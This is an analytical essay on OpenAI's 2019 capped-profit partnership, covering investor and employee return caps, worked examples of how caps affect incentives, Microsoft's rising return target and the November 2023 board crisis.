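# OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure and whether return caps constrain an AI lab's incentives

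## What OpenAI set up in 2019 and why

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI promised that investors and employees would share in the arm's profits up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. It also promised that all profits above the caps would belong to the nonprofit and so benefit humanity. The caps remained in some form until October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders moved to ordinary stock that rises with the company's value.

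A return cap limits the total that an investor or employee may receive. It helps determine who gets the money if the company succeeds, and it might also make the people who fund and run the company more careful, since they have less to gain from pressing ahead. The first effect can largely be calculated, but the second is much harder to establish because it depends on people's motives.

### A charity that needed billions

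OpenAI's founders included Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. They feared that Google, which had bought the laboratory DeepMind, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders did not want AGI to belong to a company that answers to shareholders.

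The wish to pay researchers the way a startup does is older than OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against a later restructuring, reproduces a May 2015 email in which Altman floated a project whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

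OpenAI opened as an ordinary charity. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Hedley and colleagues quote Altman's explanation from 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

Donations to OpenAI fell well short of the founders' hopes. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's legal study of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the early backers together committed $1 billion, among them Amazon Web Services, Infosys and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that about $130 million had come in by 2019.

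In its announcement of 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) named two needs that this money could not meet. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing and supercomputers because it had decided to scale up much faster than planned. It also needed to attract and keep talented people, and wanted to offer them "startup-like equity". A nonprofit of OpenAI's type has no stock, so it can take gifts and loans but cannot sell shares to investors or promise them to recruits.

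Sutskever, by then chief scientist, said in a talk at Stanford four years later that people who give to a nonprofit never see the money again, and that it is "quite a bit harder" to persuade them (Stanford eCorner, *Corporate Structure for AI Companies*, 2023). He added that most of what AI startups raise goes straight to the companies that rent out computing power. He also told the journalist Kelsey Piper that OpenAI had "reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit". Altman expected costs to keep growing, and in October 2019 he guessed that OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). For comparison, the charity United Way was taking in $4.6 billion a year.

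All of this comes from people who wanted the new structure, and some of them stood to gain from it. But their critics mostly agree that OpenAI needed outside capital. Chan Loui, who thought the later plan to end nonprofit control was a serious loss, accepted that OpenAI would probably have become irrelevant if it had kept relying on donations.

### The partnership and its rules

A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs the business, and limited partners, who share in the profits without managing it. In OpenAI LP, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Most of the staff moved to the partnership, where roughly 100 people worked on capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept some educational programmes and policy initiatives, and its board controlled the whole organisation.

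On the day of the announcement, a user of the forum Hacker News asked Brockman why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. Such a company has ordinary stock and no limit on returns, and its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Brockman answered that OpenAI had needed to write its own rules: a fiduciary duty to the charter, capped returns, and full control for the nonprofit.

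OpenAI required all investors and employees to sign agreements that the partnership's obligation to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with a notice in a large purple box. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a later holding company, opens with a similar warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one, and that it may reinvest all of its cash flow in research without owing the members anything. Chan Loui quotes a line from the operating company's papers that advises investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

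The charter makes this ranking somewhat concrete by committing OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if investors then received reduced payouts or none. Investors in an ordinary company would probably not agree to that in advance.

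Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors in March 2019. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions to pay out money to investors and employees.

These rules cover only one kind of interest, a stake in the partnership. Chan Loui pointed out that OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in it, whatever their other interests. Altman is the obvious example. Sutskever said at Stanford in 2023 that Altman held no equity while the other founders did. Under the letter of the 2019 rule, a chief executive without equity could vote on a conflict between investors and the mission, although few people would call him disinterested in how the company fares.

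The announcement left OpenAI room to change the cap later. OpenAI hoped that the structure would last until its mission was complete, but wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Its firm commitment, "legally and personally", was to the mission, and the cap was only part of the implementation. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post drafted the day after the announcement, Irpan (2020) reported critics' worry that a company that had restructured once could do so again and raise the cap from 100x to 1000x.

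### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated the cap in advance with each limited partner. It capped returns for first-round investors, including the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, at 100 times their investment, which OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July on its own terms. Fortune (2019) noted that it was not part of the first round.

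OpenAI described the cap in words. As a formula, it comes to this:

**payout = the smaller of (s × D) and (m × I)**

Here *s* is the holder's share of the company's distributions, *D* is the total the company distributes over its life, *m* is the agreed multiple and *I* is the sum invested. Whenever *s × D* exceeds *m × I*, the difference goes to the nonprofit and not to the other investors, whose shares and caps stay the same. The nonprofit therefore holds the residual claim, the right to whatever remains after everyone else has been paid.

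A cap changes nothing until it binds, that is, until the company is worth enough for the holder to receive less than he or she otherwise would. Suppose an investor buys in when the company has a valuation of *E*. The investment *I* then buys a share of *I/E*. Later rounds bring in new holders and shrink that share, an effect known as dilution, so that only a fraction *d* of it remains. The investor's uncapped payout is *d × (I/E) × D*. Setting this equal to *100 × I* and solving for *D* gives

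**D = 100E / d**

When the cap binds depends on the company's valuation when the investor bought in and on later dilution, not on the size of the investment. With an entry valuation of $1 billion and half the stake left after dilution, the 100x cap binds once the company has $200 billion to distribute. The table uses the example of an investor who put in $10 million on those terms. All the figures are illustrative, not OpenAI's own.

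| Total distributed | Payout without a cap | Payout with a 100x cap | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $250 million | $250 million | nothing |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Dilution is bad for the nonprofit, because the more of their stake early investors lose to later rounds, the more the company must be worth before their cap takes effect. The cap doesn't adjust for time. A hundredfold return is a gain of about 58% a year over ten years but about 17% over thirty, so a fixed multiple limits investments that take decades to pay off much more tightly than those that succeed quickly. OpenAI also had some control over the timing, because it had no duty to distribute anything.

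Sutskever compared this kind of equity to a bond. Unlike a normal company's, OpenAI's obligation to its shareholders was finite, and once it had paid everyone up to their caps it would become a nonprofit again. He thought this might happen around the time AI began to disrupt the economy on a large scale.

In an April 2019 article for Vox, for which she interviewed Brockman and Sutskever, Piper considered whether 100x was a serious limit. Her example, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) relayed it, was Jeff Bezos, who reportedly invested $250,000 in Google in 1998. Had he kept the shares, they would have been worth more than $3 billion by 2019, about 12,000 times his investment. Under OpenAI's cap he would have received $25 million, less than 1% of that sum, and the rest would have gone to humankind.

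Google is about as favourable a case as one could pick, though. TechCrunch took the opposite view on the day of the announcement. It argued that the profits were "limited" in name only, because $10 million would have to become $1 billion before the cap applied, and that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have served many of the same goals. In the illustration above, those multiples would take effect at $20 billion and $40 billion. Irpan placed 100x somewhere in between, at roughly an early investor's return on a really good startup but well below the return on an extraordinary one.

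Much of this disagreement depends on what people believed about AGI. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff, so nearly all of the money would exceed the caps. People who thought AGI was remote saw OpenAI as another AI startup, and because very few startups return 100 times an investment, they would expect the caps to probably never apply.

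### Two purposes

OpenAI gave two purposes for the cap over the years. The more prominent one at the start, in the 2019 announcement, was sharing. OpenAI wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and called the transfer of excess returns to the nonprofit "an important first step". In a public conversation that May, which Hedley and colleagues cite, Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe". In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal from here could ever reach. Altman said that much value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

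The capped-profit structure was a first step towards sharing the proceeds of AGI, because money that reaches the nonprofit has not yet reached the public. TechCrunch understood that the nonprofit would spend it on educational programmes and advocacy, which is different from distributing it to the public. Brockman conceded in the Vox interview that the structure still lacked "representative governance", and said that AGI should not be "just a Silicon Valley thing".

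The other purpose is to temper the pursuit of profit. Brockman's remark in the same interview that not enough gets done in a nonprofit and "too much gets done" in a for-profit hints at this, though he was describing the whole structure. Altman tied the idea to the cap in 2021, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI had been very nervous about the incentive for unlimited profit, and that with very powerful AI systems "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". Weiss likewise reads the cap as an apparent attempt to make equity holders less likely to put financial performance ahead of the public interest. In the March 2019 announcement, however, OpenAI relied on the charter, the nonprofit's control and the voting rules to keep the mission ahead of returns, and presented the cap as a way of dividing the proceeds.

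A cap can serve one of these purposes and fail at the other. A high cap is enough to share the gains if AGI is as lucrative as OpenAI expected and the cap is still in place when the money arrives. But a high cap may not temper the pursuit of profit, because an investor still far below it gains from each extra dollar just as an ordinary shareholder does.

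## Whether a return cap changes what investors and staff want

On a later version of its website, quoted by Weiss, OpenAI presented the capped structure as a way to get investors and employees to develop AGI in a manner that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability". Weiss reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows. Most people will give up a limited amount of money to protect others. If the possible profit is large enough, they may oppose decisions that are good for society but reduce the value of their stake. A cap is meant to keep the possible profit below that level.

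A return cap probably won't make the company more careful unless four things are true. Investors and staff must care about the money. The cap must lower what they would gain from reckless success. They must have some influence over the company, or what they want won't affect its decisions. And they must have no other way to profit that the cap doesn't limit.

### Money as a motive

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the move away from the nonprofit model produced unusually direct evidence about one of the founders, Brockman. The court dismissed the claims as untimely in May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, but the case had already made many private papers public. In September 2017, when the founders were at odds with Musk, Brockman wrote in his notes: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the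 economics", according to Fortune (2026). He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

So money mattered to at least one founder, although a private note from 2017 doesn't show how much it influenced later decisions. The sum he named also suggests that a high cap would have a limited effect on him, since someone aiming for $1 billion probably cares less about the billions beyond that, which are what a high cap takes away. A venture fund has more reason to care about losing a thousandfold return, because its results depend on a few enormous winners. Altman held no equity, so a cap could not affect him directly.

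A cap might also affect who invests. Investors who want the largest possible return could go elsewhere, leaving OpenAI with people who care about its mission. OpenAI did call its first investors "mission-aligned". But the cap has to be low enough to deter the others, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that it was. In a July 2019 email, which the technology news site GeekWire found among the court exhibits, she wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

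### What a cap does to a gamble

The next question is how much a cap reduces the reward for recklessness. Take an invented investment that returns nothing with 90% probability, 20 times the money with 9% probability and 1,000 times the money with 1% probability. Its expected return without a cap is

**0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.8 times the money**

Under a 100x cap, the best outcome pays 100 instead of 1,000, and the expected return falls to

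**0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8 times the money**

The holder's behaviour depends mainly on how much they gain from shifting the odds. Suppose the company could move one percentage point of probability from failure to the 1,000x outcome by rushing its research, or five points from failure to the 20x outcome by selling a product sooner. The table shows what each change is worth to the holder, as a multiple of the investment. It includes a 10x cap because that is the lowest cap at which this investor would break even on average.

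| | No cap | 100x cap | 10x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 11.8x | 2.8x | 1x |
| Gain from one more point on the 1,000x outcome | 10x | 1x | 0.1x |
| Gain from five more points on the 20x outcome | 1x | 1x | 0.5x |

The 100x cap removes nine-tenths of investors' financial incentive to pursue a 1,000x return. It doesn't change ordinary commercial pressure, because a 20x return is under the cap. A cap low enough to weaken that pressure much would leave investors expecting to lose money, and OpenAI had created the partnership to attract them.

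A return cap reduces what investors can gain from success but doesn't change what they lose if the company fails. They get nothing whether the company quietly goes bankrupt or is ruined by an accident that harms millions of people, so an investor who thinks only about money still has no reason to prefer the bankruptcy.

### When a cap turns a holder against safety

Weiss adds a complication with a hypothetical startup, Alpha, with an expected sale price of $100 million. Romeo and Juliette each own half, and each can veto decisions about safety. Only Romeo's payout is capped, and any excess goes to a nonprofit.

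Alpha's managers propose a safety feature that would be good for society. It has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, for example by reducing the risk of lawsuits. It also has a 50% chance of lowering the price to $90 million, because it may cost more to develop than it saves. On average the feature adds $5 million to the company's value. Juliette's expected gain is $2.5 million, so she supports it whether or not she cares about society. Romeo's view depends on his cap:

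| Romeo's cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if the price falls | Payout if the price rises | Change in expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

With the $500 million cap, Romeo is in the same position as Juliette. With the $5 million cap, he receives the same sum whatever happens, so he will support the feature if he cares even slightly about society. The $50 million cap causes trouble because Romeo already expects to receive as much as it allows, so a higher price gives him nothing more and a lower one costs him $5 million. Unless he cares enough about society to accept an expected loss of $2.5 million, he will veto the feature, even though it is good for both the company and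 the public.

Capped holders in this position resemble lenders, who can get back at most a fixed sum and therefore dislike risk. Weiss accepts that when profit and the public interest conflict, a cap low enough to matter brings the holder's interests closer to the public's. But when a safety measure is also a good business risk, the cap takes away the holder's financial reason to support it.

I would expect much to depend on the kind of safety measure, though.

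The feature in Weiss's example makes the sale price less certain. Many safety measures, such as testing a product before release, make it more certain because they cost a little money but prevent rare, large losses. Suppose instead that Alpha has an even chance of selling for $120 million or $80 million, and that a safety measure would guarantee a price of $98 million. The measure lowers Juliette's expected payout from $50 million to $49 million, so on financial grounds she opposes it. It raises Romeo's from $45 million to $49 million, because his payout is capped at $50 million, so he supports it. A cap near the expected payout can backfire, as in Weiss's example, but it can also make a holder more cautious than an ordinary shareholder.

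A holder's position also changes as the company grows, because the cap stays fixed. An early OpenAI investor with a 100x cap started out like Romeo with the $500 million cap. As the company's value approaches the point where the cap binds, the investor reaches the middle position, where further growth would add little to their return but losses would still reduce it. The investor becomes indifferent to profit, as the cap's defenders want, only when the company's value is far beyond that point.

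### Who can act on these motives

The 2019 rules kept investors out of management. If this had left investors with no influence, capping their returns would have added little to safety, because it would have moderated the wishes of people who could not act on them. Weiss doubts that formal control is enough. Whoever supplies a startup's money or computing power can put pressure on its directors, who may give way if the company would otherwise fail.

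Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions" at OpenAI, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described by GeekWire. These decisions needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could effectively veto a merger. Only months earlier, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with another organisation for the sake of safety. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, GeekWire reported. This is only weak evidence that the veto did not constrain OpenAI, because OpenAI had little reason to submit a request it expected Microsoft to refuse.

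Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's commercial plans is easier to see. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it could create the most value by working exclusively on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". It hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. By 2022, the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. GeekWire reports that Altman had told employees Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach this figure to justify their next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. As with the 20x outcome in the invented example, this pressure concerned ordinary success, far below the point where a high cap would matter.

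Employees also have influence, because they do the research and can leave for a competitor. The cap on their returns might therefore matter as much as the cap on investors' returns, at least for employees who joined early and hold large stakes.

### Profits outside the cap

An investor with influence may want to make money but not depend on the capped stake to do so. Weiss thinks this is a particular problem with corporate investors, which often want early access to technology and talent, or new customers for their own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture units by Strebulaev and Wang, in which only 11% said they gave financial goals priority over strategic ones. Deals that included corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023, as of mid-October.

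Microsoft invested in OpenAI directly rather than through a venture unit, but an internal email exchange from June 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), shows similar motives. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Because its computing infrastructure was inadequate, Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model. Meanwhile, Google had put the technology into its products and moved on to larger models. Nadella replied that Scott's email explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

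That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment. In their memo, which GeekWire describes, Scott warned of "gaps in experience and talent" that would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build its own programme. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, meaning a customer whose needs would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. In her July email, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return.

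Nadella's concern in April 2022 was again strategic. GeekWire reports that as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built a successful personal computer in the 1980s but relied on Microsoft for its operating system, and Microsoft came to dominate the industry. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted access to the intellectual property from the partnership. A cap on investment returns does not limit the value of that access.

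Microsoft probably did care about the financial return on its capped stake, however. In its early 2023 planning documents, it set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion it had invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). But even with a very low cap, Microsoft would still have had a strong reason to want OpenAI to advance quickly. Weiss points out that an investor who mainly wants early access to technology might push for faster research and give little attention to the risks.

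Individuals without equity in OpenAI can also have a financial interest in its growth, through their holdings in companies that do business with it. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman held interests, including the fusion energy startup Helion and the forum site Reddit. Such deals can create that interest even if their terms are fair, but they don't show that Altman made any particular decision because of it.

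### Pressures that a cap leaves alone

Competition between labs would continue even if every investor had a low cap and no other way to profit. A lab that falls behind may lose researchers and customers, and with them the money for its next generation of models. Sutskever told his colleagues in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI later published, that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year. A lab with such needs must keep impressing its funders. OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that a competitive race would make it hard to prioritise safety. Its answer was the merger promise, which did not involve the cap.

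People may also want influence for its own sake, or because they trust themselves with AGI more than they trust others. In his note about "our ability to choose", Brockman raised control as well as money. According to GeekWire's summary of OpenAI's account, the 2017 negotiations with Musk over a for-profit structure ended when OpenAI refused to give him full control. Limiting what either side could earn would not have settled that dispute.

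Another argument is that the profit motive matters less for the very worst risks. As Irpan wrote in 2019, "You can't make money if you're dead." A factory owner can profit from polluting a river that other people drink from, but nobody profits from an AI system that kills everyone. On this view, owners have the strongest possible reason to avoid that outcome with or without a cap, and the main danger is that they misjudge the risk.

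They have to recognise the danger in time, which is difficult because there may be no clear warning and each step may look safe when someone takes it. People with a lot of money at stake also have a reason to believe reassuring evidence. A cap might weaken that bias somewhat, but it provides no information about where the danger lies. Irpan also conceded that profit makes it much harder, though not impossible, for laboratories to coordinate.

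Whether OpenAI LP made matters better or worse depends partly on what it is compared with. Irpan reported that some critics compared it with the earlier nonprofit and saw one fewer lab free of commercial incentives. The capped company looks safer when compared with an ordinary for-profit, which OpenAI might otherwise have become. Irpan cautiously accepted the change, expecting it to mostly direct money to OpenAI that would otherwise have gone to other AI startups, and trusting a company that already had a safety team.

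Finally, returns above the cap go to the nonprofit. In the invented example, raising the chance of the 1,000x outcome by one percentage point adds 10 times the investment to the expected return. Under the 100x cap, the investor keeps 1 of those 10 and the nonprofit receives the other 9, so most of the financial reason to pursue extreme success passes to the nonprofit, which controls the company. Its directors cannot keep the money for themselves, and their duty to the mission may lead them to take a possible catastrophe more seriously than an investor would. But directors who expect to spend a fortune on humanity's behalf could also convince themselves that moving faster is charitable. The 2019 voting rule would not stop them, because it excludes only directors with a personal stake in the partnership.

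## How the caps were set and loosened between 2019 and 2024

In March 2019, Irpan described critics who asked what would stop OpenAI from raising a 100x cap to 1,000x. He offered no answer but accepted the plan. He reasoned that OpenAI would have needed the money if AGI came soon, and that otherwise some investors would lose money they had knowingly put at risk and some interesting research would get done. He also expected OpenAI's researchers to leave quickly for other labs if it became a fraud like the blood-testing company Theranos.

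None of these reasons depends on the cap. The cap would matter most if OpenAI became enormously valuable by selling products before it built AGI, a case Irpan left out. OpenAI roughly followed that path after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

Each cap was a term in a contract between OpenAI and one of its limited partners. Both sides could gain from raising it, since the investor would receive more and OpenAI could attract money more easily. The nonprofit would lose, because it was entitled to returns above the caps. But its board controlled OpenAI and could agree to the change, and OpenAI had reserved the right to update the structure. The public, the intended ultimate beneficiary, took no part in the negotiation.

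### A different cap for each investor

OpenAI's 100x cap applied only to the first round, although people often describe the company as having a 100x cap overall. OpenAI negotiated later caps individually, and no published formula tied them to the company's valuation.

Exhibits in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit showed that the University of Michigan had invested $20 million and that its stake had a target redemption value of $2 billion, The Next Web reported. This early cap was the amount at which Michigan's right to returns would end, not what it had earned, although the article called it a hundred-to-one return. Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation together invested $50 million at about the same time, according to Pignolet of the Detroit News. If all three stakes were capped at 100 times the investment, the investors could together receive at most $7 billion.

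The later caps were harder to discover. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. Brockman told him only that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. Microsoft invested again in 2021 but, GeekWire noted, did not reveal this until January 2023, and even then did not give the amount. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023) put the 2021 investment at $2 billion. Microsoft's third investment, also announced in January 2023, was worth $10 billion, according to Bass (2023). A Microsoft spokesperson defended the lack of detail by saying the deal was not financially material to the company.

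Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". He was apparently talking about new investors, although he could also have meant how many times over the first investors' stakes could still grow. If he meant new investors, OpenAI was offering lower multiples as the risk fell, as it had said in 2019 that it expected to do.

Outsiders could not work out how much money had to go to investors before the nonprofit received the surplus. That made the cap a weak public commitment, because a journalist or regulator could not tell whether OpenAI had loosened it without first knowing what it was.

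Less is known about the caps on staff returns. Instead of ordinary stock, OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, which are rights to a share of future profits. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that employees' returns were capped too, but it gave a multiple only for first-round investors. It is also unclear what a multiple would apply to when someone contributed work rather than money. OpenAI could have applied it to the value of the units on the day it granted them, or set a fixed sum instead, and these methods could produce very different limits.

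### Microsoft's $92 billion

The trial made Microsoft's terms public. GeekWire reports that the $92 billion target appeared in a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board. The target is about seven times Microsoft's $13 billion, and that multiple is an average over the three investments.

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella defended the figure by telling Musk's lawyer that he should write "zero" or "negative" beside the 92, because Microsoft could have lost everything. Nadella added that Microsoft had spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion. This is a reasonable argument for a high cap, although the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft other things of value. It widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI and let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI,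 about a tenth of its engineering staff.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, described how the 2023 terms affected the nonprofit. OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay every holder's target in full, and Microsoft's target was a third of that. The nonprofit would receive everything above $275 billion, but its target below that threshold was only $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. This was the same 100x multiple the first investors received, but on such a small base that it came to only about 2.2% of the total.

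Schizer was an expert called by one side, and his question about whether Microsoft's contribution was really worth 15 times the nonprofit's was meant to help that side, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his opinion. Under the well-known 100x cap, the $7 billion ceiling for Michigan, Khosla and Hoffman's foundation was about 2.5% of the $275 billion, so most of what could be paid out ahead of the nonprofit came from terms the public had never seen.

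### A ceiling that rises by 20% a year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The Economist described this as a rule change affecting the 100x cap. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge it at the time.

The testimony three years later supports the rate and the starting date, but it concerns Microsoft. GeekWire reports that a footnote in Smith's memo showed a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Luciano-Adams also applies the increase to the $92 billion, and says the sum would rise with inflation too. Both reporters are summarizing a footnote that lawyers discussed in court, so their accounts may not capture how the contract treated each of Microsoft's investments. Schizer spoke of 20% increases for investors in general, which is closer to The Economist's version.

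If the increase applied to the whole sum and OpenAI had paid nothing out, four increases would give, before inflation,

**$92 billion × 1.2⁴ = $92 billion × 2.07 ≈ $191 billion**

This is almost 15 times what Microsoft invested. OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft about $18 billion a year to stop the balance from growing. Sutskever had compared OpenAI's equity to a bond because the obligation to investors was finite. With a 20% annual increase, that obligation is finite only if OpenAI pays faster than the balance grows.

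A rising ceiling restrains a holder only if the holder's stake grows faster than the ceiling does. Let *V* be what the stake would pay without a cap, *C* the cap today and *g* the yearly growth of the stake. If *V* is below *C* and *g* is above 20%, the number of years until the cap binds is

**ln(C / V) / ln((1 + g) / 1.2)**

If *g* is 20% or less, the stake never reaches the cap. The table shows the result for a hypothetical holder whose stake is worth half the cap today.

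| Yearly growth of the stake | Years until a fixed cap binds | Years until a cap rising 20% a year binds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0 | never |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Growth of 15% a year would be an excellent long-run result for most companies, and under these terms an investor whose stake grew at that rate would be in the same position as an ordinary shareholder. The cap would still limit returns from the explosive growth that OpenAI expected from AGI, if it came quickly enough.

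One argument for the increase is that it might reduce investors' pressure on OpenAI to rush products out. Investors close to a fixed cap have a reason to demand their money soon, while those whose claims grow by 20% a year have less reason to hurry. The extra returns would come out of the nonprofit's share, though.

How much it would cost the nonprofit depends on whose targets rose. Suppose that OpenAI eventually distributes $500 billion, after four increases and with no earlier payments:

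| | No increases | Only Microsoft's target rises | Every target rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total owed before the surplus begins | $275 billion | $374 billion | $570 billion |
| Surplus for the nonprofit | $225 billion | $126 billion | nothing |

The distinction between new and old investors also affects whether OpenAI broke a commitment. The 2019 announcement plainly allowed OpenAI to negotiate terms for new money, such as the rising target it offered Microsoft in exchange for $10 billion. Raising the cap for first-round investors is different, because they had already accepted 100x and the risk that came with it. If The Economist was right that their cap rose too, the critics' fear in 2019 was well founded. A 100x cap that grows by 20% a year passes 1,000x after thirteen increases, in the late 2030s.

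### The case that 100x was too low

One could also argue that OpenAI needed to raise the first investors' cap because 100x was too tight. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less when they invested, they would reach 100 times their money by a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI reached in 2025. The best venture investments have returned 1,000 to 10,000 times the original stake. And if AGI creates nearly unlimited wealth, even a 10,000x cap would leave most of it to the public.

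The $300 billion figure leaves out dilution. By the formula given earlier, *D = 100E / d*, an investor who bought in at a $3 billion valuation and kept half of the original percentage reaches 100x at $600 billion. One who kept a quarter reaches it at $1.2 trillion. The cap also applied to money that OpenAI paid out, whereas a valuation is only what buyers think the company is worth.

Reaching the cap isn't a sign that it was too low, either, because the nonprofit gets a surplus only when investors reach their caps. The argument is stronger on how much a higher cap would cost, but that depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. At 10,000x, Michigan, Khosla and Hoffman's foundation could together receive up to $700 billion on their $70 million. That would be a small share of a near-infinite fortune, but if the company were worth $1 trillion, the cap would almost never limit their returns.

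### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its members cited what they called a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols, Luciano-Adams reports. Sutskever, who was on the board, had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The 2019 structure had given the nonprofit the power to dismiss him, and the directors used it without asking investors.

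Employees threatened to leave en masse. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let outside investors buy some of their units, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. By the next day, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for the departing team. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).

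Altman returned after five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Meyer (2023) titled his assessment *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that Microsoft's offer changed the directors' view of how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer made the staff's threat far more credible and gave Altman more leverage. This is very close to the informal pressure on directors that Weiss describes.

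The crisis is a poor test of whether a low cap would make people more careful, because the caps were much too high. OpenAI was worth far less than the $275 billion it would have needed to pay everyone's target, so most holders stood to gain from a higher valuation just as ordinary shareholders would. The crisis does show that capped stakes of this size did not make staff or Microsoft willing to accept a costly decision by the nonprofit, even though every employee and investor had signed an agreement that put the charter first.

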